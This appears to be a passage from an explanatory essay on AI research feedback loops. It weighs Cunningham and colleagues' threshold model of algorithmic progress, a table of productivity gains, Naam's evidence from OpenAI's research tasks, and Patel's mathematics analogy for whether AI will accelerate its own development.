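1. **How much better algorithms get when research effort increases.** Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, has roughly tripled each year. So has research effort. One doubling of effort therefore goes with about one doubling of efficiency.
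2. **How much more capable models get when algorithms improve.** Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index.
3. **How much research effort increases when models become more capable.** Nobody has measured this directly.

For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must help research as much as another doubling of effort would, or roughly 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

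To see whether this is realistic, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI did not help at the start and use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which they think is very likely too high. Each point then corresponds to a 9 percent gain. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration, though the loops seem to be strengthening.

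Repeating the calculation for other gains shows how far the loop is from the threshold. The two lowest gains are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Further doublings from each doubling of efficiency | Times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
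| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 12-fold | 17% | 1.01 | 1.0 |

The last row happens to match the Slack polls, but the staff were describing a later model, which probably scores well over 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A twelvefold gain spread over more points would fall short of the threshold.

All the rows probably overstate the gain in research effort, because they assume it equals the gain in staff productivity, and research also needs compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour likewise contributes a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort only 1.6-fold, and the loop would have to be about five times stronger, rather than 1.8 times.

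But the rate of algorithmic progress, the first of the three quantities, is uncertain enough to reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, depending on the scale of the models and which improvements count. At 10-fold, with research effort still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, and the fourfold gain exceeds it. At 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18 percent. Their estimate of research effort may also be out of date, since it doesn't account for the recent surge in spending on agents. If effort is growing faster than they assume, each unit achieves less and the threshold is higher.

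An average over 16 points also hides any change along the way. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the next few points could help more than the last few. Ord's warning about measurements over a limited range applies here. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, so they don't use it to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

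Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration either. Suppose a training process has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part a hundred times more efficient cuts total compute by almost half, but further improvements to it would save very little. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt". They also consider that AI might rapidly get better at optimising algorithms, and at other work that is easy to check, without improving much at the rest of what people do. Benchmark scores could then rise sharply with little effect on the economy.

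They propose that companies publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and running agents for research, and how much compute they use to train new models. The figure for agents matters most because there is almost no public information about it. A company could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This would be much cheaper than an experiment, but it would again rely on guesses.

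### Naam's objection and Patel's reply

Naam's estimate that the loop must become five to ten times stronger is close to what Cunningham's model implies if staff productivity has risen two- to fourfold and labour contributes a third of research effort. Naam's most original evidence is OpenAI's record of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86 percent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and their July results were no better than the average.

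Benchmarks suggest that AI can handle much longer tasks. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks 80 percent of the time. By one of Epoch's rules of thumb, GPT-5.6 Sol should manage about four hours, 16 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's own research. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but a gap this large is a good reason not to use benchmark horizons to forecast when AI can do research alone.

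The flat line from January to July is weaker evidence. Researchers tend to give a better model harder work, so a task that takes a person 15 minutes in July may be more difficult than a 15-minute task in January. They can also step in when the model would have succeeded anyway, because helping is quicker than waiting. OpenAI later estimated that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents completed unaided doubled between March and November, which suggests that the line didn't stay flat.

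According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating, but METR has since found one, at least inside Anthropic. This doesn't undermine his point about diminishing returns. Noahpinion describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each further unit of progress has required more research spending. Their economic model also suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Faster progress at a rising cost is what one would expect if friction were strong but companies could still spend enough to overcome it.

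The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the best case on the other side, though he doesn't present it as an answer to Naam. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

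Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, by his account, a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research is surprisingly similar to the mathematics AI excels at, because both contain many easy discoveries that nobody has had the patience to make. If he is right, a poor record on short research tasks is a poor guide to what AI will do a year later, just as its arithmetic in 2023 was a poor guide to its mathematics in 2026.

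This is a strong reply to anyone who extends Naam's flat line into the future, but a weaker one to the argument about diminishing returns, because a system that makes the easy discoveries faster also runs out of them sooner. Cunningham and colleagues note that many people have seen this happen when AI agents optimise algorithms on their own.

The analogy also depends on how easily a result can be checked. A computer can verify a formal proof without training anything, whereas a new model architecture may need a large training run before anyone knows whether it works. Naam expects AI to become superhuman in fields where checking is easy and nearly perfect, so he and Patel disagree mainly about whether AI research is one of them. Parts of it clearly are, since a researcher can quickly find out whether a change makes an existing model run faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more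 with this kind of work than with architectures.

Companies could therefore test Patel's claim by recording which improvements come from AI. If nearly all of them are easy to check, the current acceleration looks more like a growth spurt. His analogy becomes much more convincing if AI begins to contribute new architectures and training methods that still work at full scale. According to McCandlish's statement about METR's report, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.
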